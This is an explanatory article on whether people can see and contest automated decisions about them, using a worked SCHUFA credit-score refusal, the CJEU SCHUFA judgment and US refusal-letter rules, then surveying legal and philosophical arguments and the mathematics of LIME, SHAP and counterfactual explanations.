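# Whether people can see and understand the decisions automated systems make about them

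## Automated decisions and what an affected person can see of them

An automated decision system is software whose output determines or strongly influences a decision about a person. Banks use these systems when deciding whether to grant loans, employers when sorting job applications, welfare agencies when setting benefits, and platforms when deciding who may keep working through them. Some systems follow rules that people wrote, while others use a model, which here means a formula that a computer has fitted to records of past cases to predict new ones.

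The operator is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and the vendor is the one that built or sells it (EU law calls them "deployer" and "provider"). The affected person is the person the decision concerns. Much of the debate about these systems concerns opacity, which means being unable to see or follow how a decision came about. Whether a decision is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. The vendor's engineers may know a formula by heart, while the bank clerk who reads out its result and the customer who hears it may be unable to see it.

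### A loan refusal from start to finish

A refusal is easier to follow in Germany because the country's central private credit bureau, SCHUFA, began publishing the formula of its new credit score in 2026. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, which some 11,000 companies can query, according to the consumer guide *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026). The applicant described below is invented, but her points come from the points table reprinted in that guide.

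A woman applies to a lender and fills in a form with her income, occupation and debts. The lender then queries SCHUFA, whose file contains information that is not on the form: the age of her oldest bank account and credit card, the number of companies that have asked about her, and any bill she left unpaid after repeated reminders. SCHUFA does not store or pass on her income. Suppose the file wrongly records that she moved into her flat six months ago, when she has lived there for twenty years.

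SCHUFA calculates the score by adding up points on twelve criteria, to a maximum of 999. Our applicant gets full points on eight criteria, including 264 for a clean payment record. She loses 55 points because she has no mortgage, and 10 because she has never taken out an instalment loan and so has never paid one off. She loses another 117 because banks made three inquiries about her in three different months last year, when she was shopping around for a cheaper bank account. She loses 94 because of the wrong address date. Her score is 999 − 276 = 723.

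A score decides nothing until someone sets a threshold. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the whole decision as one comparison: the lender approves if

$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau.$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the information on file about the person, $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate of the probability that she will repay, and $\tau$ is the lowest probability the lender will accept. The hat indicates that the estimate may differ from the true probability, and the tilde that the information on file may differ from the truth about her. The lender sets $\tau$ according to how much risk it is willing to take, so $\tau$ cannot be learned from data.

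Suppose this lender uses a points score and refuses everyone below 750. Applicants between 750 and 780 fall into what US regulators call a "gray band", where a caseworker reviews the file and decides. Our applicant has 723 points, so the lender refuses her and no person considers her case. SCHUFA could not have warned her, as it tells consumers that it cannot say which score will lead to a contract because each of its customers has its own rule and adds its own data.

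Finally, the lender sends the applicant a letter, for which it may use a sample text provided by American law. *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, includes a sample for lenders that use credit scoring. The sample states that the applicant did not score enough points and lists four reasons, such as "Insufficient bank references". It has no space for the points she got on each item, their weights or the pass mark.

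CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, accepts two methods for turning an applicant's total score into a list of reasons. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she falls furthest short. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, a notice may list "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". A woman who has not moved in twenty years may see that reason and guess that something is wrong with her file. To find out, she has to use two other rights mentioned in the letter, a free copy of her credit report and a way to dispute what is in it.

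Each party to such a refusal knows a different part of it:

| Step | Vendor (credit bureau) | Operator (lender) | Caseworker | Applicant | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Her credit file, without her income | Her form and the bureau's report | Both, if the case reaches a person | Her form; the file if she asks | Nothing about her |
| Score | The number and the formula | The number, generally without the formula | The number | The number, if she asks | The formula, if the vendor publishes it |
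| Threshold | Nothing | The rule, which it sets | Depends on the lender | Nothing | Nothing |
| Action and letter | Cannot supply the lender's reasons | The decision and the reasons it selected | Own reasons, if he or she reviewed the case | The decision and, in the US, the main reasons | Nothing |

*Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a German woman, referred to as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA what it had stored about her and demanded that it delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score, which was 85.96 according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which elements went into the calculation and how much each one weighed, claiming that these were trade secrets. It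 added that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

That answer left her with no one else to ask, since the lender generally does not have the scoring logic either. Lenders and credit bureaus in the United States similarly pass the question to each other, and the sample letters state that the credit bureau "is unable to supply specific reasons" for the refusal. The German court that first heard OQ's appeal found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that where a lender draws strongly on a score, calculating the score already counts as a decision about the person. One of its reasons was that applicants might otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either company. OQ had complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the ruling came in December 2023.

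### Four layers of visibility

"Transparency" can mean several things in these cases, and an affected person may have one of them without the others. It helps to separate four layers:

1. Existence: she knows that someone used an automated system in deciding about her.
2. General rules: she knows what the system takes into account, how much each item counts, and how often the system gets people wrong.
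3. Reasons in her own case: she knows what led to this result for her.
4. Means to contest: she can check the data and the calculation, put her objection to someone with the power to change the decision, and get an answer.

OQ had existence, and a number. The American letter gives an applicant reasons in her own case and a route for disputing the credit report, but very little of the general rules. With its new score SCHUFA has done roughly the opposite. The company calls it "the world's first completely transparent score" for credit checks, and as far as the arithmetic goes the claim is fair: anyone who knows what is on file can redo the sum. (The points table does not contain error rates, so even the layer of general rules is only partly there.)

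*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reviews cases that advice centres recorded between March and May 2026, after the rules were published. People reported that their rating had dropped with the changeover although their finances had not changed, and that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general remarks about the procedure. One man wrote to ask for information and a correction and had heard nothing a month later. Another asked SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address and was told he must first buy a certificate from the registration office. Advisers chose these cases because they were striking, so, as vzbv notes, they cannot show how common such problems are. They do show that a person can have the complete formula and still be stuck at the last two layers.

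Published rules may also differ from the rules in use. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers would start with the new score, and that banks will not apply it until 2028. A customer who calculates her new score as 723 points today may therefore be dealing with a bank that uses a different score. For the older scores, SCHUFA describes the types of data it uses, such as past payment defaults and the number and duration of credit contracts.

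### Simple models, complex models and explanations

The 2026 score is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. In the most complex models, thousands of quantities interact and no one, including the developers, can trace a result by hand. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of adjustable numbers, are the usual example. Lending has moved some way toward this complexity. In CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), examiners describe car lenders whose scoring models sometimes used more than a thousand input variables.

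An interpretable system can still be hidden from the people it makes decisions about. Credit scoring has mostly worked by adding up points for each characteristic, according to a guide by ULD, the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. A table of these points would fit on a sheet of paper, but if the vendor keeps it secret, a rejected applicant knows no more about her refusal than if a neural network had produced it. The vendor could fix this by publishing the table, whereas publishing the millions of numbers inside a large network would help almost no one understand it. Even a published table would show people only how their score was calculated, not why each characteristic counts. One of the consumers in the complaints asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?", though they evidently understood that moving house lowers the score.

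When nobody can read a model directly, operators turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. One common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the result (SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods). Another is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Our applicant might be told, "If banks had made no inquiries about you in the past year, you would have had 840 points and received the loan."

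An explanation that comes from outside the model can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. The American rule on credit refusal letters makes a similar demand. For example, a lender that considers only bank references may not tick "insufficient credit references" because it is the closest box on the form. Lenders with complex models may not meet this demand. CFPB examiners found car lenders that had never checked whether their procedure for choosing the reasons in their letters gave accurate results. The CFPB does not disclose the lenders' names or number, so the finding shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

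### Changing the facts or disputing the decision

A refused applicant can seek recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a different decision next time, or pursue contestation, which means showing that the decision was wrong and having it reversed. Our applicant could do either. If she stays with her bank for a year, the inquiries drop out of the count and her score rises to 840. If she proves how long she has lived in her flat, it rises to 817 at once. Both scores meet the lender's cutoff, but only in the second case was the original decision wrong, and the lender owes her a correction.

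Freiesleben and colleagues judge a lender's decisions by the lender's own standards. By those standards, a refusal is wrong if the applicant would in fact have repaid, or if her true data, properly assessed, put her above the lender's threshold. They then identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a refusal.

The simplest reason to contest a decision is wrong data, as in our applicant's case. A less familiar reason is predictive multiplicity, which means that several equally accurate models may give the same person different decisions. Suppose a lender could have trained ten equally accurate models, of which six would refuse the applicant and four would accept her. At least four of the ten are wrong about her, whatever the right answer is, so a lender that picked one at random ran at least a 40 per cent risk of misjudging her. A third reason is evidence that the model doesn't consider.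 One man in the vzbv complaints had more than 300,000 euros at his disposal, no debts, and a score of 695. Savings are not among the twelve criteria, so correcting his file would not help him. He would need someone at the lender who was willing to look at his bank statement.

That list deliberately leaves out post-hoc explanations. The paper contains a proof that a counterfactual, even one that conflicts with sound common sense, can show only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, so the model may still be right about her. Telling people what to change helps with recourse, but it does much less for someone who thinks she should not have to change anything.

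### Two claims, and the evidence on them

The literature on these systems contains two opposing claims. The first is that automation puts reasoning on record, because software needs an explicit procedure that an auditor can rerun on the same inputs years later. A loan officer, by contrast, may never have told anyone, or quite known, why an applicant seemed unreliable. The second is that automation hides reasoning behind trade secrecy or inside models too large to follow, and splits it between companies so that neither can account for all of it. SCHUFA's published table supports the first claim, and OQ's five years support the second.

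Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Conceptual arguments clarify what each claim implies, but not how often it is true. Mathematical proofs establish what a type of explanation can or cannot do when their assumptions hold, and formal models show how firms and applicants would behave given certain motives. Tests on data measure accuracy and faithfulness for particular models and data sets. Experiments show what participants understand in a controlled setting, usually with nothing of their own at stake, and surveys record what people say they know and want. Field studies show what operators disclose in practice, while legal decisions determine what they must disclose in the disputes that reach court. Documented failures prove that a harm occurred and often show how, but nobody knows how many other failures never came to light.

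## Arguments that automation exposes or hides the reasons for decisions

Suppose a firm prefers white applicants for its sales jobs because its customers buy more from white salespeople. American law forbids this, but a rejected applicant has to prove that it happened. If a manager did the hiring, she can ask for his reasons, but he may lie, or he may sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with his choice, because people often come up with their reasons afterwards without realizing it. Statistics may not help her either. If the firm has hired ten people for the job in five years, and twenty qualifications could plausibly matter, there are too few similar applicants to compare.

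Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that automation exposes the reasons for decisions. They hold that discrimination is easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision, as long as the law requires firms to keep the right records.

### Running the decision again

Their argument depends on a distinction between two programs that people usually lump together. The *trainer* takes records of past employees, an outcome that someone at the firm has chosen (sales revenue, for instance) and a list of facts it may draw on. From these it produces the *screener*, which gives each new applicant a score. With $D$ for the records, $y$ for the outcome and $V$ for the permitted facts,

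$$f = T(D, y, V),$$

where $T$ is the trainer, $f$ the screener and $f(x)$ the score of an applicant with characteristics $x$.

An investigator may learn little from reading a screening program's code, and Kleinberg and colleagues concede that one generally has to run a program to know what it will do. But an investigator who has the code and the data can run the program repeatedly. To test whether an applicant was rejected because of her sex, she can change only that entry in the applicant's data and compute the score again. To test whether the choice of outcome explains a gap between men and women, she can train a new program to predict a different outcome from the firm's files. If she suspects that the firm built a bad model on purpose, she can train her own on the same data and check whether it predicts much better than the firm's.

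The same method shows what a different rule would have done. Using survey data on 4,743 Americans who had attended college, Kleinberg and colleagues compared admission rules that all let in the same share of weak students (14 per cent with a grade average below 2.75). The class chosen by a model without access to race was 7 per cent black, compared with 19 per cent for a model with access to race. An admissions committee could not provide such figures, because it cannot decide the same applications a second time without remembering its first decisions.

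Kleinberg and colleagues somewhat overdraw the contrast between software and people when they write that nobody can experiment on a human decision-maker by varying the inputs. They also cite an experiment that did this across many employers, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applicants with typically African-American names were called back much less often than similar applicants with common white names. Software still has a real advantage, because researchers can rerun an individual decision, which they cannot do with a manager's rejection of a particular applicant.

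Testing a model by changing one input can also mislead. Americans of different races tend to live in different neighbourhoods, so an address can stand in for race. An investigator who changes an applicant's race but not her address may get the same score, even though the model gives black applicants lower scores because of where they live. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To catch stand-ins, the investigator needs the training data and the recorded outcomes as well as access to the screener.

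Someone at the firm still chooses the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the firm trained its model to predict punctual attendance, which happens to favour men. To judge whether that choice was honest or a pretext, Kleinberg and colleagues would compare it with the firm's old performance reviews and promotions. If attendance played no part in them, the choice looks suspicious. Automation therefore replaces many obscure human judgements with a few that are more likely to leave a record.

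All of this assumes that the records exist and that the investigator can get them. Companies that run web searches or place online ads retrain their models constantly and may keep no copy of the version that made a given decision. Public agencies often buy their systems from vendors who refuse to reveal how the systems work. Kleinberg and colleagues say that without new rules on storage and access, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They are therefore comparing a well-regulated algorithm with an ordinary manager.

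### Proofs about a rule that stays secret

Operators have reasons to resist disclosing their systems, and some are good, such as keeping tax cheats from learning what triggers an audit. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) still want such systems to be checkable, but argue that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for this. When a model has learned its rule from data, the code may contain only the learning method. Even a reader who understands a published rule may wonder whether the operator used it on her.

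Their alternative starts from a modest goal, which they call procedural regularity. The operator should fix its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, apply the same rule to everyone, and be able to reproduce each result from the inputs. If a decision involves chance, as in a lottery, no interested party should control the draw. (A computer can redraw thousands of times in minutes until a favoured candidate wins.) Cryptography makes it possible to demonstrate the use of a fixed rule while the rule stays secret:

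1. The operator computes a *commitment* from its rule, a short string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can recover the rule from the string, and the operator cannot later find a different rule that fits it.
2. It publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, and keeps the key that opens the envelope.
3. It does the same for the data and the result in each case.
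4. It adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical demonstration that the hidden rule has a certain property, for example that it ignores race. The proof reveals nothing else about the rule.
5. In a dispute, a court can order the operator to open the envelope, and anyone present can check that the contents match the string.

If an operator loses the key or refuses to use it, people can see that the operator has broken its promise, but they cannot tell what it is hiding.

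These guarantees are strong but narrow. Kroll and colleagues stress that a rule can be perfectly regular and still be bad. Such a proof also would not catch wrong data, since a lender can put a faulty credit file through the same formula as everyone else's. The method has to be built into the system from the start, because testing cannot establish everything about software that was not designed to be checked. The proofs can also be inefficient for some uses. Kroll and colleagues illustrate the idea with a redesign of the US diversity visa lottery, so their article shows what operators could do but gives little evidence of what they do.

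### Secrecy, lack of skill and sheer mismatch

People who say that automation hides reasoning may mean different things. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity: companies and governments keep systems secret, most people lack the skill to read code, and the way machine learning optimises does not match the way people reason. The third remains even for a skilled reader with full access. In one of Burrell's examples, a small neural network recognises handwritten digits. A person would look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the network's inner units do not divide the task up that way.

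Each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and an expert can make up for a person's lack of technical skill, but neither removes the mismatch between how complex models compute and how people reason. Some researchers, including Cynthia Rudin, would avoid that mismatch by using interpretable models for important decisions.

*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) is mainly about secrecy. Pasquale compares modern life to a one-way mirror because companies know the details of people's lives, while people know almost nothing about how companies use that information. An analytics firm may label a worker "unreliable" and never tell her. He says companies keep outsiders ignorant through technical barriers such as passwords, legal duties of silence, and obfuscation, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages. Forced disclosure may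 not help if firms respond by making their dealings more complicated, and in that case he wants regulators to limit the complexity.

Pasquale calls opacity "remediable incomprehensibility", and for credit scores he seems to be right. SCHUFA's decision to publish its new formula shows that secrecy there was a choice. For other systems, the word "remediable" is doubtful. A London School of Economics blog post quotes the reviewer David Auerbach, who objected that even insiders cannot control the effects of their own algorithms. His objection is close to Burrell's mismatch, and it makes the one-way mirror a poor image for systems that neither insiders nor outsiders understand. Pasquale's evidence is also limited. He concedes that outsiders cannot tell whether a secret ranking is honest or self-serving, and what the public does know comes largely from lawsuits and leaks, which are more likely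 to reveal bad cases than ordinary ones.

Government agencies raise a different problem, because their rules are supposed to be public. Under American law, an agency that makes a general rule must let the public take part, and an agency that decides an individual case must give the person notice and a hearing. *Technological Due Process* (Citron 2008) argues that automated systems make rules and decide cases at once, without the safeguards required for either. Programmers often change a benefits rule when they translate it into code, usually without meaning to, and the system then applies the changed rule to everyone. A claimant who looks up the official rule will therefore not find the one used to cut off her benefits.

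A claimant may not be able to find out afterwards why an automated system made its decision about her. Citron reports that the benefits systems of Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. If the claimant does get a hearing, the officer may presume that the computer is right. An expert could explain the system's logic, but American courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit, and this test works against her. In an invented example, an expert costs 50,000 dollars and her claim is worth 3,000. The expense looks absurd in her hearing, even if the same fault has affected 10,000 other people.

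Better engineering would fix most of the problems Citron describes, since an agency can build a system that logs every step. Her cases come from one generation of welfare software, so they cannot show how common such faults are now. The argument about costs is more likely to hold as systems improve, because it applies to any system that is expensive to decipher, even if it keeps good logs.

### Visible to whom

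Kleinberg and colleagues call screening algorithms far more transparent than humans, while Citron writes of systems that decide in secret. Yet both broadly want stored records and a competent person with the authority to examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind an expert working for a plaintiff or a regulator, with access to the training data, whereas Citron is thinking of a person who has lost her benefits and has at most a letter to go by.

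People with access to a system may be able to see how it works when the person it affects cannot. SCHUFA could recompute OQ's score at any time during the years in which she could not learn how it was calculated. Much of the dispute disappears once it is clear whose access each claim is about. Kleinberg and colleagues are right that someone with the data can test a model in ways that no one can test a manager, but the people being scored generally do not have the data, as Pasquale argues. His complaint is partly that engineers can see what those people cannot, so pointing to the engineers' access does not refute him.

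Access for investigators and publication to everyone are different kinds of visibility, and neither guarantees the other. An investigator's access helps a rejected applicant only if she suspects something, finds a lawyer and persuades a court to order disclosure. She won't get that far if nobody tells her that software was involved. A published points table does not include the records used to set the points, so an investigator who had only the table could not train a rival model and compare the two.

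Some of the best-known arguments about explanation are about whether an expert's access is enough, and distinguishing between kinds of reader does not settle that question.

### One standard for people and software, or two

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) objects that critics of automation sometimes demand more from software than from human decision-makers such as loan officers. When people explain a decision, they give their reasons, and nobody asks about the state of their neurons. The paper concludes that explanations of algorithms should also give reasons and need not describe a model's inner workings. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports a related objection, that a right to explanation would demand more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good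 scientific practice now provide.

A stricter standard for software could also backfire. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that trains a model on its managers' past hiring choices and finds that the model mostly picks men, which suggests that the managers were biased. If the firm scraps the model and lets the managers hire as before, the bias continues and the firm loses the evidence of it.

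Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, defend a double standard for certain situations, including some in automated transport. The literature on screening decisions adds three arguments for their side. First, a fault in a widely used score affects applicants at every company that buys it, while a prejudiced caseworker harms only the people whose cases she handles. Second, Zerilli and colleagues rely on the fact that people cannot report what goes on inside them, but a firm can store its training data and hand it over, so it seems fair to ask more of the firm. Third, where officers defer to the computer, as Citron describes, a claimant needs better evidence to challenge its output than to challenge a fallible colleague's opinion.

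These are good reasons to give investigators more access to software than anyone could have to a human mind. They are much weaker reasons to require a more detailed letter from a bank that uses a model than from one that employs a loan officer. Both sides can be right if operators of automated systems face a stricter standard than human decision-makers for what they must keep and open to inspection, but the same standard for the reasons they owe applicants.

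### Why the affected person might need the reasons herself

Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that applicants need explanations even if experts can inspect a system, because people have an interest in informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them and to pursue those interests effectively. Huang and Grote discuss one of her examples, Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down by employers for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. To complain, Behm had to know that the tests had led to his rejections. He also had to show that his illness explained the results and did not matter for the work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support this. An applicant with the same test score and the same explanation, but without such reports, might have had no case.

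An outside expert who re-ran the model could establish that a low test score led to Behm's rejection, but only Behm could say what the score meant in his case. Re-running a credit formula would likewise not reveal a wrong address date in the file. Some mistakes are found only if the affected person learns enough to recognise them.

A person who checks a decision made about her cannot detect every kind of mistake. Kroll and colleagues point out that she cannot tell whether a rule discriminates, because that shows only across many people, and that she has little reason to report an error in her favour. They add that most individuals are ill-equipped to review how a computer reached a decision. Huang and Grote therefore argue that experts should produce evidence that a model is reliable and fair overall, which the public can rely on much as it relies on science, while individuals need information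 they can use to challenge a particular decision. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) had already called for regulators to be able to test scoring systems and for individuals to be able to contest their scores.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argued that carefully verifying a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and theories about why a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong.

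The argument that proven accuracy can replace an explanation fits medicine better than lending or hiring. A clinical trial follows both the patients who got the treatment and those who did not. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan, so if its model wrongly refuses a whole group, the lender has no record of the mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the *selective labels problem* and note that it has received little systematic study. Accuracy is therefore hardest to prove in the decisions where it would have to replace an explanation. Even if a lender could prove that its model was right 95 per cent of the time, the model would misjudge 500 of every 10,000 applicants. Each of them would need some way to show that the model was wrong about her, and its overall accuracy would count as evidence against her.

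Explanations can also fail the people who receive them. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) lists limits of transparency as an ideal, including that it can favour seeing over understanding and that it achieves little if those who see have no power to change anything. The complaints about SCHUFA's published score illustrate these limits. *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, a critical reply to Pasquale in boundary 2, similarly criticises debates that treat transparency and control as all people need. These are arguments against stopping at disclosure, and Vredenburgh could accept them, because self-advocacy takes both knowledge and someone who has to listen.

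The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a reason. Dancy (2023), in *Artificial Justice*, holds that we can assess a prediction about what someone will do without examining the model's internal workings. It is enough to measure the model's accuracy and vary the inputs to see which facts influence the result. Kleinberg and colleagues take a similar view of discrimination cases, where the legal question, whether sex or race made a difference, is known in advance. An investigator can test this on a model of any size.

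An applicant who only wants to know why she was refused has no specific question to test. Some car lenders' models have a thousand inputs. Changing each one alone may not reverse the refusal, and there are 499,500 pairs to try next. Huang and Grote suggest letting affected people test a limited number of changes they choose, which would give them a small share of the access an investigator has. That would help an applicant who already suspects that her address or test score is to blame. But if no short list of facts accounts for the result, she could use up her trials without finding a reason, and even an investigator with unlimited trials might not find one.

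## How explanations are computed and what has been proved about their limits

An operator can test a model with a thousand inputs on far more variations of an applicant's record than anyone could read through, so giving the applicant short reasons requires a method for condensing the results. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search can all do this without access to the model's internals. They run the model on altered copies of the record and reduce the outputs to a few numbers or a single sentence. What the applicant can learn from the explanation depends on which variations the method tries and what information it discards.

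### Drawing a straight line near the applicant

A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Copy the applicant's record many times and change some entries at random in each copy.
2. Run the model on every copy and keep the outputs.
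3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real record.
4. Fit a linear formula with only a few inputs to the weighted outputs.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the applicant's record, $z$ an altered copy and $D$ the distance between them. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly distant copies stop counting, and $\Omega$ penalises long formulas. (In the original version, $g$ works on a simplified record made of on/off switches, such as whether a word occurs in a text.)

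Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that classified newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the words that most influenced the result included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training texts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheist class. A developer who sees that list knows that the program relies on a quirk of the data. A rejected applicant may not recognise such a quirk, because she has never seen the training data.

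Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model bends sharply even close to the applicant, a straight line may not describe it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and reporting that figure with the explanation. Two runs on the same applicant can also produce different coefficients, because the copies are random and can differ between runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several such sources of uncertainty in LIME.

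### Sharing out the difference from the average

SHAP starts from the model's average output over a comparison group, often the people in the training data. It then assigns each of the applicant's inputs a share of the difference between her output and that average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing the difference from game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint gain among players.

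Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, income and debts, and its average output is 0.6. Among people with the applicant's low income the average is 0.3, among people with her debts it is 0.5, and for her exact combination the output is 0.1. If we reveal her inputs one at a time, each gets credit for the change it causes, and the order matters:

| Order of revealing | Income's share | Debts' share |
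|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 |
| Debts, then income | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 |
| Average | −0.35 | −0.15 |

SHAP reports the averages. For any number of inputs, with $F$ the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ the expected output when we know only the inputs in $S$, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

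The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The shares always add up to the whole gap, a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

In the example, the effects add up to the total change in the output, since −0.35 − 0.15 = 0.1 − 0.6. Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up separate effects, only the Shapley values have this property and two others. The second is that an absent input gets no effect, and the third is that an input's assigned effect doesn't shrink when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression yields the Shapley values if a particular set of weights replaces its distance weights. The uniqueness proof makes SHAP look better founded than its rivals, whose settings are partly a matter of taste.

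Software usually approximates Shapley values. Twelve inputs can be revealed in 479 million orders, which involve only 4,096 different subsets, but a thousand inputs have too many subsets to compute, so programs use a sample. They also need values for the inputs that are still hidden. A common shortcut draws these from the data as if they were unrelated to the known inputs, so the program runs the model on people who could not exist, such as a nineteen-year-old with a thirty-year-old bank account.

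When a score simply adds up points, each criterion's SHAP value is the applicant's points on it minus the average person's points. Ranking the criteria by how far the applicant falls below that average is one of the two methods that the CFPB's commentary accepts for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter. A lender that uses this method with a points table is therefore already ranking its reasons as SHAP would.

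### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation leaves the shares aside and looks for a different record that would have got a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have got her the loan. They wanted such statements to serve three purposes: helping people understand a decision, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what to change. To find one, the computer searches for a record $x'$ that solves

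$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term penalises records whose output misses the target $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the applicant's real record. The program raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

Distance needs a common scale for pounds, years and exam marks. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's typical spread in the data:

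$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of people's values from the median value. If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median and time in a job two years from it, a £10,000 raise counts as being as far away as two more years in the job. The formula also tends to change a few inputs and leave the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short.

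In their own test, the choice of distance measure made a large difference. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam (LSAT) score, then searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, and race fixed at one of its two values, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, although the students' real averages were between 2.4 and 3.7. With the scaled distance, it changed only the exam score for three students. For the two black students, it changed both the score and their race, as in "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'".

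Race therefore affected the network's predictions for those two students. But as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race did not matter. The white students' explanations never mentioned race, even though they came from the same network.

The three white students would have needed a further search to discover that. Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, searches in the opposite direction, looking for conditions that settle the decision whatever else changes. A rule such as "loan term above 31 months and a checking account of a certain type" is an anchor if nearly all altered copies of the applicant's record that satisfy it get the same decision as the applicant. The proportion that do is the anchor's precision.

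### One attribution, two opposite models

People often use an attribution to infer what would happen if the input changed. In a study of cancer trials, for example, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites that study and proves that such inferences are not guaranteed to be correct.

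The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Here, a method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, it gives each input the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference record to the applicant's.

The problem is already visible with a single input. Suppose a lender's model uses only income. The comparison group consists of two customers with incomes of 20 and 60 (in thousands), and the applicant earns 40. Models C and D give these outputs, where higher is better:

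| Income | 20 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Model D | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

Both models give the comparison customers an average of 1 and the applicant 0.5, so completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in both cases. The explanation is therefore the same for both models, even though a raise to 45 would improve her result to 0.6 under model C and lower it to 0.4 under model D.

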